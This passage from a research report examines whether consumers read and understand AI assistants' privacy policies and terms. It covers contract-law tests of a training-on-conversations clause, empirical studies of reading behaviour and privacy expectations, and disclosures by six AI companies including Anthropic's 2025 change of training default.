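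Under the directive, judges may not assess the fairness of terms that define the main subject matter of the contract, or whether the price is adequate for what the consumer gets, provided those terms are in plain, intelligible language. The reasoning is close to Easterbrook's, that buyers and competitors can keep in check the terms people consider when choosing. Member states may protect consumers further by letting judges review even these terms, as the Court of Justice confirmed in a ruling that Lexploria, a legal research service, reproduces.

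### One training clause under each test

Suppose an AI company's terms allow it to train its models on users' conversations unless they opt out in the settings. Even if they opt out, the company may still train on conversations it flags for safety review, as in Anthropic's contract. An adult in the US opens a free account by ticking "I agree" without reading the terms, and she never visits the settings. A year later she hears about the training clause and objects.

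Easterbrook would probably enforce the training term. Training is part of the product, the user could have read the terms, and rivals are free to attract her with better ones. His argument about prices also has some force, since a company that could not train on free users' conversations might offer them less. But the buyers he wrote about could return the product, while closing her account does not remove what a model has already learned from a year of her conversations.

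Under Llewellyn's approach, her blanket assent covers the clause unless it is unreasonable or undercuts the bargain. People could disagree in good faith about whether it is unreasonable, particularly for conversations about health or money. Rakoff would presume the clause unenforceable and have the company justify it. Striking it out might not settle the matter, because a judge would then have to decide under copyright and privacy law alone what the company may do with her conversations, and those rules are in dispute.

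The opt-out weakens her argument under section 211(3) because it makes a user who knew of the training clause less likely to have refused the deal. Surveys might show that most users dislike training on their conversations, but the company can answer that they would still have signed up and switched training off. She has a better argument about flagged conversations, which she cannot withhold, but she still needs evidence that the company had reason to expect people like her to refuse the deal if they had known of the clause.

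An unconscionability claim would probably meet the procedural requirement under the new Restatement, because the judge would presume that she never considered the clause. It would probably fail the substantive requirement, because she received a free service and could have stopped the training at any time, and many judges would not see that as grossly one-sided. The result could change if the company also claimed a right to publish her conversations, or hid the setting that stops the training so well that few users could find it.

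Her case is stronger if the company made her a promise. Anthropic advertised "Privacy-first AI" on its sign-up page before it introduced training on consumer chats. Under the new Restatement, a user who joined before then could argue that the change undermined a promise on which the bargain was based. Anthropic could reply that the phrase was too vague to be a promise about training, and that the switch for turning training off gave users a fair chance to reject the change. No court is known to have decided either point.

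If she lives in the EU, the judge must first decide whether the clause belongs to the main subject matter of the contract. She came to the assistant for answers to questions, which suggests that training is secondary and the clause is open to review. The company might argue instead that her data are the price of a free account. *Paying with Personal Data* says that consumer law is difficult to apply to services without a money price, partly because it is often unclear what the consumer gives in return. Even then, the clause is exempt from review only if it is plain and intelligible. A clause that permits use of conversations to "improve our services", without mentioning training, would have trouble meeting that condition.

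If the clause is open to review, the *Aziz* question is whether the company could fairly assume that she would have agreed to it in a negotiation. A clearly explained clause with an easy switch has a reasonable chance of passing this test. The exception for flagged conversations might survive too if the company uses them only to make the model safer, but a broader exception would be harder to defend. Fairness also matters under the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law. *Pre-formulated Declarations of Data Subject Consent* notes that, under one of the regulation's recitals, pre-written declarations of consent should not contain unfair terms. Even if the clause is fair, the company still needs a separate legal basis under the regulation before it trains on her conversations.

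## Do people read and understand terms of service and privacy policies?

Very few people open terms of service or privacy policies, and most of those who do leave long before they could have finished reading. Those who read them may misunderstand the text, or understand it but be able to do little about what it says. A shorter policy might help people who find the text too long, but it won't help those who never open it or who have no setting to change.

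### Opening the text

The best evidence on what people do comes from *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?* (Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen, 2014), which tracked 48,154 monthly visitors to the websites of 90 software companies. Only one or two of every 1,000 shoppers opened the licence agreement, the contract that sets out what a buyer may do with the program.

An earlier version of the study, Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen (2009), covers 66 companies and explains the method. A research firm recruited a representative panel of US households and recorded every web page they visited in January 2007, and for how long. The researchers searched these records for the addresses of licence pages and counted a stay of one second as opening the licence. Because many people visit a software company's site for manuals or help, the researchers tried several definitions of a shopper, but the results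 changed little. Of 120,545 visits to software retailers in which someone viewed at least two pages, 55 included the licence. Of 3,534 monthly visitors who began to check out, 6 opened it. The median time on the licence page was 29 seconds, while an average licence would take at least eight minutes to read.

These data are old, and the researchers left out companies that made buyers click "I agree" beside the licence, the arrangement closest to signing up for an AI assistant. Web tracking would also miss anyone who read the licence later, while installing the program. Marotta-Wurgler (2012), in *Does Contract Disclosure Matter?*, found that across 81 software retailers, a more prominent licence had almost no effect on how many shoppers read it.

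In *The Biggest Lie on the Internet*, Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch (2018) tested clickwrap by asking 543 students to sign up for NameDrop, a social network that did not exist. Of these students, 74% used the quick sign-up option and never opened the privacy policy. Those who opened it spent an average of 73 seconds on it, though it takes about half an hour to read. The terms of service appeared on every student's screen, and students spent an average of 51 seconds on them. One clause, quoted in a blog post by Sovern, had users agree to "immediately assign their first-born child" to the company. Another let NameDrop pass data to employers and the US National Security Agency. In all, 93% of the students accepted the terms, and 98% missed these clauses.

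The students all came from one communications class, so the researchers repeated the experiment with 500 Americans aged 50 and over, who tend to say they worry about privacy online. Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch (2022), in *Older Adults and "the Biggest Lie on the Internet"*, report that 77.6% of them skipped the privacy policy. This time the terms required users to give up a kidney or another "redundant organ", and 83.4% accepted. About 17% refused, more than twice the share of students who had refused the first-born clause.

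Participants in both experiments had nothing at stake. The older participants thought they were reviewing a site before its launch and had been told they could delete their accounts afterwards. Someone who noticed the kidney clause could also reasonably assume that no court would enforce it. The experiments are therefore good evidence that people don't notice what is in the terms, but much weaker evidence of what they would accept if they did.

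Smaller experiments that Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch summarise mostly had similar results. None of the 120 people who tried a fake search engine in 2011 clicked on its policy link. In a 2013 experiment, almost 80% of 64 people ticked the agreement box without opening the linked policy. A second group in that experiment saw the 451-word policy itself on the screen and spent close to a minute on it. That is about half the time a full reading takes, but far more attention than people give a policy they have to open through a link.

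Surveys give very different results. In one from 2019, 65% of Americans over 50 said they read privacy policies. Asking people whether they read them is evidently a poor way to find out, so a company can't rely on a tick beside "I have read the privacy policy" as evidence that the user knew what was in it.

### Can a few readers protect everyone else?

Some economists and lawyers think it doesn't matter if most people never read the terms. According to the informed-minority argument, a seller with bad terms loses the few customers who check them. If the seller can't tell those customers from the rest, it can keep them only by offering everyone good terms. Judge Easterbrook's faith in "competition among vendors" in the *ProCD* case depends on something like this argument.

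A simplified version of the model in Bakos and colleagues gives an idea of how many customers must read the terms before good terms pay for the seller. Suppose a program sells for a price *p* and costs almost nothing to copy, and good terms add *c* to the seller's cost per copy. A fraction *r* of customers read the terms and buy only if they are good. Everyone else buys regardless. The seller earns *p* − *c* per customer with good terms and (1 − *r*)*p* with bad ones, so good terms pay only if *r* is at least *c*/*p*.

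The researchers put *c* at about 20% of the price, based on what software companies charge for a year of maintenance and support, so at least one customer in five would have to read the terms. They observed about one in a thousand doing so. At that rate, a seller of a $50 program would offer a better term only if it cost less than about five cents a copy. The model also favours the argument by assuming that everyone who opens the licence understands it and walks away if it is bad. But Marotta-Wurgler found that people who read the licence were just as likely to buy when its terms were one-sided.

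Bakos and colleagues also checked whether customers learn about bad terms elsewhere, from reviews or the technology press. They looked at visits to 25 popular sites that might carry such information. In 148,552 shopping sessions, three people opened a page about licence terms, and one of those pages was a joke licence.

Some evidence points the other way. Marotta-Wurgler had earlier examined 647 software licences and found that nearly all were harsher than the law's default rules, but not all were as harsh as the law allows. We would expect harsher terms if customers were completely ignorant and nothing else restrained sellers. Concern about reputation or lawsuits may restrain them, however, and the tracking data can't rule that out. A company might also improve a clause in response to very few readers if doing so cost almost nothing, though the researchers doubt that this happens.

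The argument has a further problem when applied to AI assistants. It assumes that the company can't treat readers and non-readers differently, but an opt-out default lets it do so. Someone who reads the policy and dislikes training on conversations can switch it off and stay, while the company goes on training on everyone else's. Because these users have less reason to leave, the company has less reason to change the default. Even if a third of users read the terms, they might protect only themselves.

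### How long the texts are

*The Cost of Reading Privacy Policies* (McDonald and Cranor, 2008) gives the most famous estimate in this field. An American who read the policy of every website they visited would need about 40 minutes a day, or more than 240 hours a year. Applied Social Media Lab's *Reading Between the Lines* (2026) still uses the 40-minute figure. McDonald and Cranor divided the length of typical policies by reading speed and multiplied the result by the number of sites people visit, without observing anyone read.

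That total explains why nobody reads every policy, but not why someone who talks to one AI assistant every day doesn't read its policy. *A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models* (Tao, Pan and colleagues, 2025) measured the length of such policies, using a web archive to collect 74 versions up to August 2025. The versions come from nine of the 11 AI companies in the study, because Google's and Meta's main policies cover all their products. The average version had 3,346 words, or about 13 minutes of reading at 250 words a minute. The table covers the five companies with the most versions.

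| Company | Average words | Minutes at 250 words a minute | Versions | Period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2,797 | 11 | 22 | Feb 2021 – Jun 2025 |
| Anthropic | 3,768 | 15 | 13 | Feb 2023 – May 2025 |
| Mistral | 2,462 | 10 | 12 | Sep 2023 – May 2025 |
| xAI | 5,646 | 23 | 9 | Nov 2023 – Jul 2025 |
| DeepSeek | 3,625 | 15 | 7 | Nov 2023 – Jul 2025 |

The September headline of Cawley (2026), *Privacy policies on top LLMs take over 20 minutes to read*, gives a higher figure. At 250 words a minute, 20 minutes is enough to read 5,000 words. xAI's policies were already longer than that on average. In January, Project Liberty's newsletter *Your AI chatbot history is being collected and used* (2026) put Anthropic's at 5,000 words and OpenAI's at 3,000, or about 12 minutes. Twenty minutes is therefore realistic for some leading assistants and too high for others.

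Tao and colleagues describe AI policies as 53.6% longer than those of ordinary software, but their comparison figure of 2,178 words dates from March 2019. They deliberately chose an old baseline because newer software often has AI features of its own, but this makes AI companies look more unusual than they may be. The Australian consumer group CHOICE measured the policies of 75 leading apps and websites and found an average of 4,000 words (*Privacy policy comparison reveals half have poor readability*), and by that standard the AI policies are ordinary.

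Someone who confides in ChatGPT about their health would need to read the privacy policy more than once, although eleven minutes per reading is not much to ask. OpenAI has published 22 versions, roughly one every ten weeks, and Anthropic's policy changed even more often. The privacy policy is also only one of the texts to read. Pandit and colleagues counted seven documents in ChatGPT's contract, compared with one for Mistral's Le Chat.

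Someone who did keep up would have noticed real changes. Tao and colleagues compared successive versions sentence by sentence and labelled 3,463 edits by hand. Most were additions, concentrated in the sections on what the company collects and on particular countries or groups of users. New products and regulators' actions seemed to prompt most of the changes. After Italy temporarily banned ChatGPT, for instance, OpenAI said more about training and gave users more control over it. Some smaller edits also mattered, as when Mistral changed "best practices" to "good practices" in describing how it filtered personal information out of its training data.

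### Understanding the text

Researchers usually measure difficulty with a formula. The Flesch-Kincaid grade level, which Tao and colleagues used, estimates how many years of US schooling a text requires:

grade = 0.39 × (words per sentence) + 11.8 × (syllables per word) − 15.59

A text with 25 words per sentence and 1.8 syllables per word gets a grade of about 15.4, or about three years of university. The median grade for AI policies rose from 14.8 in 2023 to 15.7 in 2025, while the median for ordinary software in 2019 was 13.2. Incogni's *Gen AI and LLM Data Privacy Ranking 2026* (2026) applied a different formula, Dale-Chall, to the policies for 13 assistants and rated them all at college-graduate level. Incogni sells privacy services, but anyone can check a readability score.

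These formulas measure sentences and words, so they don't test whether a reader can tell what the company will do. A reader could understand every word of OpenAI's right to "improve our Services" without realising that it covers training.

Tao and colleagues tried to measure vagueness by counting sentences with at least one vague word, such as "might" or "sometimes". In 2025 three quarters of the sentences in AI policies had one, down from 81% in 2023. The share was similar in policies for general software, at 72% in 2021. "Might" can also be accurate when a company doesn't know whether something will happen.

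Even people who read policies for a living can get confused. Incogni reports that since July 2026 Anthropic's privacy policy has said that it uses people's input for training unless they opt out. Later in the same article, Incogni says Anthropic uses conversations only if people opt in. The second passage may be left over from an earlier draft, since Anthropic's wording had changed a few months before. Still, a user who looked the question up there could come away with either answer.

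Testing people is more informative than scoring texts. Turow and colleagues (2023), in *Americans Can't Consent to Companies' Use of Their Data*, gave more than 2,000 US adults 17 true-or-false statements about how companies may collect and use data online. Of these adults, 77% got nine or fewer right, which would be a failing grade at school. About eight in ten did not know that HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, doesn't stop health apps from selling data about their users. The survey tested general knowledge and didn't give participants a policy to read, so the results don't show how well people understand a policy they have just read. They do show what people know beforehand, which matters because someone who wrongly believes that the law forbids a practice has little reason to look for it in the policy.

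*What Users Ask, Policies Miss* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) summarises a study by Zhang and colleagues in which people read the privacy policy and user agreement of a commercial AI product, first as they normally would and then word by word. On the first reading, they often read superficially and missed important points. Careful reading helped, but it did not settle their main worries, which were about training and getting their data deleted.

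Regulators have pushed for years for simpler terms and privacy policies, but simpler notices did not improve understanding in an experiment reported in *Simplification of Privacy Disclosures* (Ben-Shahar and Chilton, 2016). The researchers asked people for intimate personal information and varied the privacy notice that came with the request. Some notices followed the design advice of regulators and experts, and another used a warning label. None of them changed how well people understood the notice, how much they revealed or what rights they thought they had. This was one experiment in a survey setting, where people may trust the researchers whatever the notice says. Still, anyone proposing a simpler notice for an AI assistant should have to test it on users rather than assume it will inform them.

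The 2013 experiment with the 451-word policy is more encouraging, since people did spend time on a short text that they could not avoid seeing. But spending a minute on a policy doesn't mean they understood it. Tao and colleagues note that OpenAI and Anthropic now let people ask an AI model about the companies' policies. That could help someone who wants to know one thing without reading 3,000 words, but not someone who doesn't know there is anything to ask.

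### When the text has no answer

Sometimes the problem is the policy rather than the reader. Liu and colleagues collected 4,994 privacy concerns from Reddit discussions of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek, and compared them with the companies' January 2026 policies. They found 3,137 mismatches. In 40.7% of these, the user seemed unaware of relevant information, and in about 9%, the user distrusted the company. In the remaining half, the policy fell short, most often because it did not address a feature specific to AI.

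Reddit users are not typical, and the researchers searched for popular threads with privacy keywords, which favours people who already worry about privacy. They also relied partly on a language model to sort the material, so the even split between users and policies isn't a precise estimate for the public. It is still evidence against blaming everything on careless users, because many of these people had asked a sensible question that the policy didn't answer. Reading the policy also wouldn't do much for those who distrusted the company, because a policy is only the company's word, which they already doubted.

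### Acting on what the text says

A person who has read and understood a policy still needs a way to act on it, and most assistants now let users opt out of training. Incogni found a simple switch with no drawback on eight of the 13 assistants, including ChatGPT, Claude and Grok. Gemini also has a switch, but using it stops new chats from appearing in the user's history. Kimi users have to email the company and prove their identity. Meta says that people can object to training but doesn't explain how, and Incogni found no working opt-out for the Chinese assistant Z.ai.

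Few people seem to use these controls. Tao and colleagues cite a survey of 211 users of conversational AI in which only 7% had opted out of training. Some of the other 93% may have been happy to help improve the model, while others may not have known they could refuse, or may never have got round to it. Neither companies nor critics can tell from this figure alone how many users were willing.

Some people don't act because they think it is pointless. Most of the Americans Turow and colleagues surveyed said they had little control over what marketers could learn about them. Draper and Turow had named this attitude "digital resignation" in 2019. Turow and colleagues argue that people can consent only if they know what companies do and believe they can do something about it, and that most Americans meet neither condition. Resignation may also explain why the few people in Marotta-Wurgler's study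 who read the licence bought the software whatever it said, though they may equally have decided that the terms didn't matter much to them.

Users have some reason to feel resigned. Incogni found that none of the 13 assistants lets people remove their data from a model that has already trained on it, so a user who opts out of training after a year can protect only later conversations. Moving to a competitor often changes little, because most of the companies train on consumer conversations by default. Opting out also covers only training, and no setting stops OpenAI from sharing data when it decides that someone has broken its rules. A user who reads that term and objects to it can stop using ChatGPT or avoid sharing the most sensitive information with it.

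## What do users expect of an AI assistant, and do the terms change it?

Since so few people read the terms, most of what users expect of an AI assistant must come from elsewhere, such as news reports or experience with other services. In a 2025 survey, ChatGPT users tended to doubt that their conversations would stay private but still objected to anyone sharing them. Experiments suggest that the wording of terms does little to change such views before something goes wrong. Afterward, however, fine print can convince people they have no right to complain.

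### Judging a flow of information by its setting

In *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004), the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum proposed an influential account of privacy that distinguishes it from secrecy. On her view, people share information in settings that have their own norms about where it may go next, and passing it on respects privacy if it follows those norms. A patient who tells a doctor about depression expects the doctor to tell a specialist if necessary, but not the patient's employer.

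Five things define a flow: the type of information, the person it is about, the sender, the recipient and the "transmission principle", meaning the condition under which the information moves, such as consent or confidentiality. Changing any of them can turn an acceptable flow into a violation. *Going Against the (Appropriate) Flow*, by Shvartzshnaider, Apthorpe, Nissenbaum and colleagues, uses this scheme to find privacy policy statements that leave out such details or can be read in several ways. For instance, a statement that OpenAI may share data with "industry peers" doesn't identify the recipients.

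Expectations of this kind are about how an assistant should behave. The theory is harder to apply to an AI assistant because the same person may use it for medical advice in the morning and as a search engine in the afternoon, and those settings have different norms. Researchers therefore have to ask users what they consider acceptable.

### What ChatGPT users find acceptable

*Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (Tran, Lu and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 300 Americans who use ChatGPT. Each read 30 short scenarios in which somebody had received their ChatGPT conversations, and rated how appropriate this was and how much it would concern them. The survey software built each scenario at random from seven parts: the recipient, the country, the purpose, which conversations were involved, whether anyone had asked or told the user, whether the conversations were anonymous, and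 whether personal details had been removed. In one of the 10,080 possible combinations, a government agency in the EU gets a user's conversations about health, names included, to train future AI models, and nobody tells the user.

On average, participants rated the scenarios 37.6 out of 100 for appropriateness and 67.3 for concern. The table gives the estimated effect of some of the changes on appropriateness.

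| Change to the scenario | Effect in points out of 100 | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody told the user (instead of asking for consent) | −4.2 | Yes |
| Someone told the user but did not ask (instead of asking for consent) | −0.4 | No |
| Personal details left in | −2.0 | Yes |
| Conversations not anonymous | −1.4 | Yes |
| Purpose is training AI models (instead of improving the user experience) | −0.4 | No |
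| Recipient is a government agency (instead of a hospital) | −0.2 | No |

Only the safeguards made a detectable difference, and their effects were small. If a US hospital asks for consent, then receives anonymous conversations without personal details to improve people's experience with AI, the estimate is 41 out of 100, still below the midpoint. Without any of the safeguards, it falls to 34.

Tran and colleagues emphasise asking people in advance, but their participants gave almost the same ratings when someone had only told the user about the collection. A company could cite this result in favour of relying on notice. However, the user in these scenarios actually knows about the collection, and a privacy policy that the user never opens doesn't give them that knowledge.

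The recipient and the purpose made no detectable difference, which is odd because Nissenbaum's theory gives both a large role. Tran and colleagues suggest that people may object to any sharing, whoever receives the data. Participants may also have stopped noticing the details after a dozen near-identical paragraphs. When the researchers asked directly about different uses, the answers varied a lot. Participants were fairly willing to let a chatbot use their chat history to personalise its answers (62.9 out of 100), lukewarm about using it to improve search results (47.7) and opposed to using it to make their social media posts more popular (26.6). This fits the idea that people want information to stay in the setting where they shared it, although the researchers added these questions after registering their plan for the study.

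The finding that the country made no difference is less reliable, because the published table gives the same appropriateness figures for China and the EU as for two of the recipients, apparently a copying error.

In the same survey, 82% of participants rated chatbot conversations as sensitive or highly sensitive, though only about 22% chose "highly sensitive". They considered these conversations more sensitive than emails, less sensitive than phone calls and about as sensitive as their browsing history. Many had discussed private matters with ChatGPT anyway, including health (47%), personal finances (35%) and mental health (27%).

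Participants were asked whether their chats would stay private, and their average answer was 40 out of 100, on the disagreeing side of the scale. Their predictive expectation of privacy was therefore fairly low, but they also rated most of the sharing as inappropriate, so their normative expectation was higher. A company therefore can't establish that users accepted the sharing just by showing that they expected it.

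These results can't be generalised to everyone who uses an AI assistant. The participants came from an online panel in one country and included higher shares of men, Democrats and graduates than the US population. Nearly nine in ten used ChatGPT on a free account or without one, so the survey provides little evidence about business users. It also left out people who avoid ChatGPT because of privacy concerns.

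The scenarios also differ from the practices that AI companies' terms describe. They involve sharing conversations with a recipient, so they don't directly test whether OpenAI may train its own models on its users' chats or have its staff read them. The closest they come to police access is naming a government agency as the recipient or fighting terrorism as the purpose. Neither had a detectable effect, but participants might have answered differently about a detective with a warrant.

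Other research identifies some of users' worries, but not how common each one is. In interview studies that Tran and colleagues summarise, people feared that companies would sell their chats to data brokers and doubted that they could permanently delete those chats. Another team analysed 2.5 million posts from a Reddit forum about ChatGPT and found that users became more aware of privacy after security incidents and the launch of new features. News of such events may influence users' predictions more than a revised privacy policy does.

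### Privacy in the middle of a task

People who express firm views about privacy in a survey may forget them while working on a task. In *Understanding Users' Privacy Reasoning and Behaviors During Chatbot Use*, Nezhad, Castro and Arroyo (2026) watched ten computer science students use an imitation of ChatGPT. The students thought aloud while doing tasks such as drafting emails and summarising long texts that contained names, addresses and other personal details. The researchers did not tell them the study was about privacy.

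In the first session, the students concentrated on the tasks and showed little concern for privacy. In the second, a panel appeared whenever they tried to send a message containing certain personal details. The panel highlighted the details and offered to remove them, replace them with fake ones or make them more general. It also had shortcuts to two of ChatGPT's settings, including the one that turns off training. With the panel, the students thought more about privacy and did more to protect it. They also became more aware of the training setting and used it more.

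The study's ten computer science students can't represent the public, and the personal details they handled came from the researchers' materials, not their own lives. The panel always came second, so practice may also explain some of the change. Even so, the study is a reason not to read too much into users' behaviour. The students who sent personal details in the first session were mostly thinking about the task and had not weighed and accepted the privacy risks. A well-timed prompt was enough to change what they did.

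### Vague and explicit policies

If terms shaped expectations, a clear statement of a practice should affect them more than a vague one. Lawyers treat the two differently. In September 2013 Judge Lucy Koh let a lawsuit over Google's scanning of emails go ahead. As Glist and McMeley (2013) explain in *What's in Your Privacy Policy?*, she rejected Google's argument that users had consented through its terms and privacy policy. She did not decide whether Google was liable.

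In *Is Privacy Policy Language Irrelevant to Consumers?*, Strahilevitz and Kugler (2016) tested whether ordinary people draw the same distinction. They showed large samples of Americans short excerpts from the privacy policies of Facebook, Yahoo and Google. Some people read vague versions, including wording that judges had found insufficient to notify users, while others read explicit ones. According to the University of Chicago Law School's *Bringing Data to the Privacy Debate*, one sample had 1,441 people, and the excerpts covered practices including Facebook's facial recognition and Google's analysis of emails.

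The wording made no measurable difference, although many participants read the excerpts closely. Whichever version they saw, they generally thought that agreeing to it allowed the company's practices, but they still found those practices intrusive. Strahilevitz's explanation is that lawyers focus on the language, while other people draw on experience and may assume the law already allows such practices.

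Users seem to agree that they gave permission, which a company could welcome, but they probably did not get that belief from the text, since they give the same answer whatever it says. They can also believe that a company has permission without believing that it should. The result suggests that a company can improve its position in court by making its policy more explicit, without changing what its users believe. A judge might care that Anthropic's contract is more explicit about training than OpenAI's, but many users would probably take both as permission.

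In *Privacy Notices as Tabula Rasa* (2015), Kirsten Martin, who studies business ethics, had people rate scenarios about online tracking, either by whether the tracking met their privacy expectations or by whether it complied with a privacy notice. They thought the notice protected them more than it did, and they read into it what mattered to them. Strahilevitz and Kugler's participants, by contrast, found permission in wording that judges had considered inadequate. Both groups seem to have interpreted the text according to what they already believed.

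Even an alarming policy may not bother people much. Ben-Shahar and Chilton asked people about risky sexual behaviour in the experiment where simpler notices failed to improve understanding. Chilton told the law school that their clearest notice said they would sell the answers and give them to insurers. People were satisfied with that policy, and so was a control group that saw only a blank screen.

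### Feeling bound by fine print

Terms seem to have more influence once something has gone wrong. In *A Psychological Account of Consent to Fine Print*, Wilkinson-Ryan (2014) ran five short experiments on how people judge customers who accept terms without reading them. When she asked about the moment of agreement, participants recognised that nobody can read everything and doubted that such consent means much. But they thought a customer harmed by a term had consented to it and was to blame, however burdensome the terms would have been to read.

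In another of her experiments, a phone customer lost a promotional rate after a late payment because of a clause deep in the contract. Wilkinson-Ryan (2025) reports in *The Psychology of Misleadingness* that 74% of participants thought the customer had consented to the clause, even though nobody had warned the customer about it. She also describes an experiment in which a car rental company put an unfair term either in a short contract at the counter or in a packet of papers handed over after signing. Participants considered the term fair and enforceable in both cases.

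That experiment comes from *The Perverse Consequences of Disclosing Standard Terms* (Wilkinson-Ryan, 2017), which concludes that disclosing a harsh term does not change people's choices beforehand but leads them to assume later that the term is enforceable. Participants were more willing to challenge a company policy than a contract term, even if the company had hidden the term. OpenAI's privacy policy is not part of its contract, so users who knew this might feel freer to object to the policy. But few users are likely to know, especially if they saw both documents mentioned in the same line of small type.

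People can feel bound by a contract even after a company has lied to them. Furth-Matzkin and Sommers (2019), in *Consumer Psychology and the Problem of Fine Print Fraud*, described a man who takes out a car loan because a salesperson promises it has no fees. He signs the contract without reading it, and it charges $2.99 for every payment. Of 57 people without legal training, 84% thought a court would make the borrower pay and 62% thought he had consented, but only 32% thought it fair to charge him. A comparison group of 57 students and alumni of Harvard and Yale law schools had similar views on fairness, but only 51% expected him to lose in court.

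The researchers then asked 100 other people what they would do in a similar situation. When the contract included the fee, 73% said they would simply pay and 10% said they would turn to the law. When the salesperson told the same lie but the contract didn't mention the fee, only 15% said they would simply pay and 57% said they would turn to the law. Very few people in the first group even planned to complain to the company or warn others.

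A third experiment, with 151 people, varied separately whether the seller lied about the fee and whether the contract contained it. If the fee was in the contract, participants thought the customer was about equally bound whether or not the seller had lied. But the lie affected whether they thought it reasonable to expect no fee. When the seller had lied and the contract contained the fee, average agreement on a seven-point scale was 4.56 that the customer's assumption was reasonable and 6.12 that a court would enforce the fee. Many participants evidently thought an expectation could be reasonable, in the everyday sense, even when a court would enforce a clause that contradicts it.

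They may have been too pessimistic about the law, although courts do sometimes enforce fine print. William's story comes from a case in which the US Federal Trade Commission acted against a loan company, which refunded $1.5 million and waived another $1 million in fees. But in a mortgage case that inspired another scenario, the judges held borrowers to the written terms because the borrowers should have read them.

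In a fourth experiment, telling people that the law might let William out of the contract reduced the share who would just accept the fee from 65% to 26%. The fine print still had some effect, because these participants thought William was more bound than did participants whose version of the contract had no fee.

All four experiments used hypothetical stories, and people may act more boldly or more timidly when their own money is at stake. Wilkinson-Ryan describes an experiment by Zev Eigen that offers some evidence from actual behaviour. People began an online survey that turned out to have 480 tedious questions. They answered a surprising number before giving up, and answered more if Eigen had encouraged them to think of the arrangement as a contract.

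### Why silence is weak evidence

None of these fine-print experiments involved an AI assistant. A hidden fee appears on a bill, but users may never find out that their conversations help to train a model. Those who do find out would probably react much as the participants did. Someone who joined Claude for its "Privacy-first AI" and later learns about the training may check the terms, find the clause, blame herself for not reading it and never complain to Anthropic, even though she didn't expect the training and still thinks it wrong.

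Terms can therefore discourage complaints without shaping what anyone expected. This weakens an argument companies might make, that users must be content because so few object. Some users probably are content, perhaps including the people in the ChatGPT survey who would let a chatbot use their history to personalise its answers. But a lack of complaints doesn't show whether users are content or have given up. To find out, a researcher would have to ask users what they expect before showing them the terms, and then ask separately whether the terms changed what they think will happen, what they think is right, or only their willingness to complain.

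Furth-Matzkin and Sommers argue that regulators should pursue deceptive companies themselves instead of leaving it to customers to sue. As they acknowledge, regulators often rely on complaints to learn where to look, so fine print that discourages customers from complaining may also keep regulators from noticing a deceptive practice.

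## Can a privacy policy justify training on users' conversations?

In 2025, six of the largest US developers of AI assistants trained their models on consumers' conversations by default, or at least reserved the right to. They disclosed this mostly in privacy policies and related web pages. Whether such disclosure is enough to justify the training depends partly on where the user lives. In the United States, the main legal questions are whether the company broke a promise and whether it gave proper notice when it changed its terms. In the EU, a company also needs a legal basis for the training, and regulators do not assume that users expect something just because it appears in a privacy policy.

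### What six companies disclosed

King, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, compared the policies of six US companies that belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group for AI safety and security. By some estimates, these companies have nearly 90% of the US chatbot market. The Stanford researchers began with each company's main privacy policy as of May 2025 and followed its links to other documents about the chatbot. They also opened a new account with each assistant and collected policies from the sign-up process, the chat window and the settings. They ended up with 28 documents, including some FAQs.

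They labelled the relevant passages by hand, and a second researcher checked each person's labels. Most of their categories came from California's consumer privacy law, which all six companies have to follow. They added others for practices that existing laws don't cover, such as using chats as training data.

They concluded that all six developers train on chats by default. The table is current as of May 2025, except that Anthropic's row includes a change it announced that August.

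| Company and assistant | Trains on chats by default? | Way to opt out? | Chats of users under 18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon (Nova) | Policies silent, but a notice in the app allows it | Not stated | Not stated |
| Anthropic (Claude) | Yes | Yes | No accounts for under-18s |
| Google (Gemini) | Yes | Yes, but not clearly explained | Used for ages 13 to 18 only if they opt in |
| Meta (Meta AI) | Yes | Not stated | Not stated |
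| Microsoft (Copilot) | Yes | Yes | Not used |
| OpenAI (ChatGPT) | Yes | Yes | Not stated |

The companies' documents often use "may" or "could", and King and colleagues assume that a company does whatever it has not ruled out. That assumption is sensible for someone deciding what to type into a chatbot, but it doesn't prove that Amazon or Meta has trained a model on anyone's chats. The researchers also count four companies as apparently training on children's conversations. Google's documents addressed this and required teenagers to opt in. The researchers inferred it for Amazon, Meta and OpenAI because those companies accepted teenagers and didn't mention treating their chats differently.

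The researchers have stronger evidence for their finding about where the companies put this information. In nearly every case, they found practices in a secondary document that the main privacy policy left out. For OpenAI they needed six documents: the main policy, a data processing addendum and four FAQ pages. Some of the secondary documents were easier to read than the main policy, and users could open them directly from the chat window. But companies usually email customers about substantial changes to the main policy and not about changes to the secondary documents. A user could therefore read the main policy, watch for emails about it and still miss a change in how the company trains its models.

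These policies have changed since then, though apparently not by much on this point, judging by the opt-outs that Incogni found in 2026.

An opt-out default matters because most people don't change their settings. King and colleagues also criticise the wording of OpenAI's switch, "Improve the model for everyone", which they think makes people feel guilty about turning it off. But the wording can only affect people who find the switch, and the company's default applies to everyone else.

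### Anthropic's change of default

Until September 2025, Anthropic was the exception among the six. King and colleagues quote its earlier privacy policy, under which it would use a conversation for training only if the user had "explicitly opted in".

Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy*, published on 28 August 2025, announced the new arrangement and described it as "giving users the choice" to let Anthropic use their data to improve Claude. Users already had that choice under the old rule, but the new one changed the default from off to on.

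Existing users saw a pop-up about the new terms, with an "Accept" button and a training switch labelled "Help improve Claude". Anyone who did not want their chats used for training had to turn the switch off before clicking "Accept", as the Institute of Chartered Accountants of India explained in *Anthropic's Claude to Begin AI Training on User Chats by Default*. New users saw the same switch when they signed up. Early accounts, such as Goldfarb's *Updates to Anthropic's Claude AI Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025), reported that existing users had until 28 September to decide, but Anthropic's announcement gives the deadline as 8 October. After that date, existing users had to choose before they could continue using Claude.

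Anthropic would keep conversations for five years if the user allowed training, and for 30 days otherwise. Deleting a conversation would keep it out of future training. The change covered the Free, Pro and Max plans, including the coding tool Claude Code when people used it with those accounts. It did not apply to customers under Anthropic's commercial terms, who include businesses, government bodies, educational institutions and developers who build on Claude.

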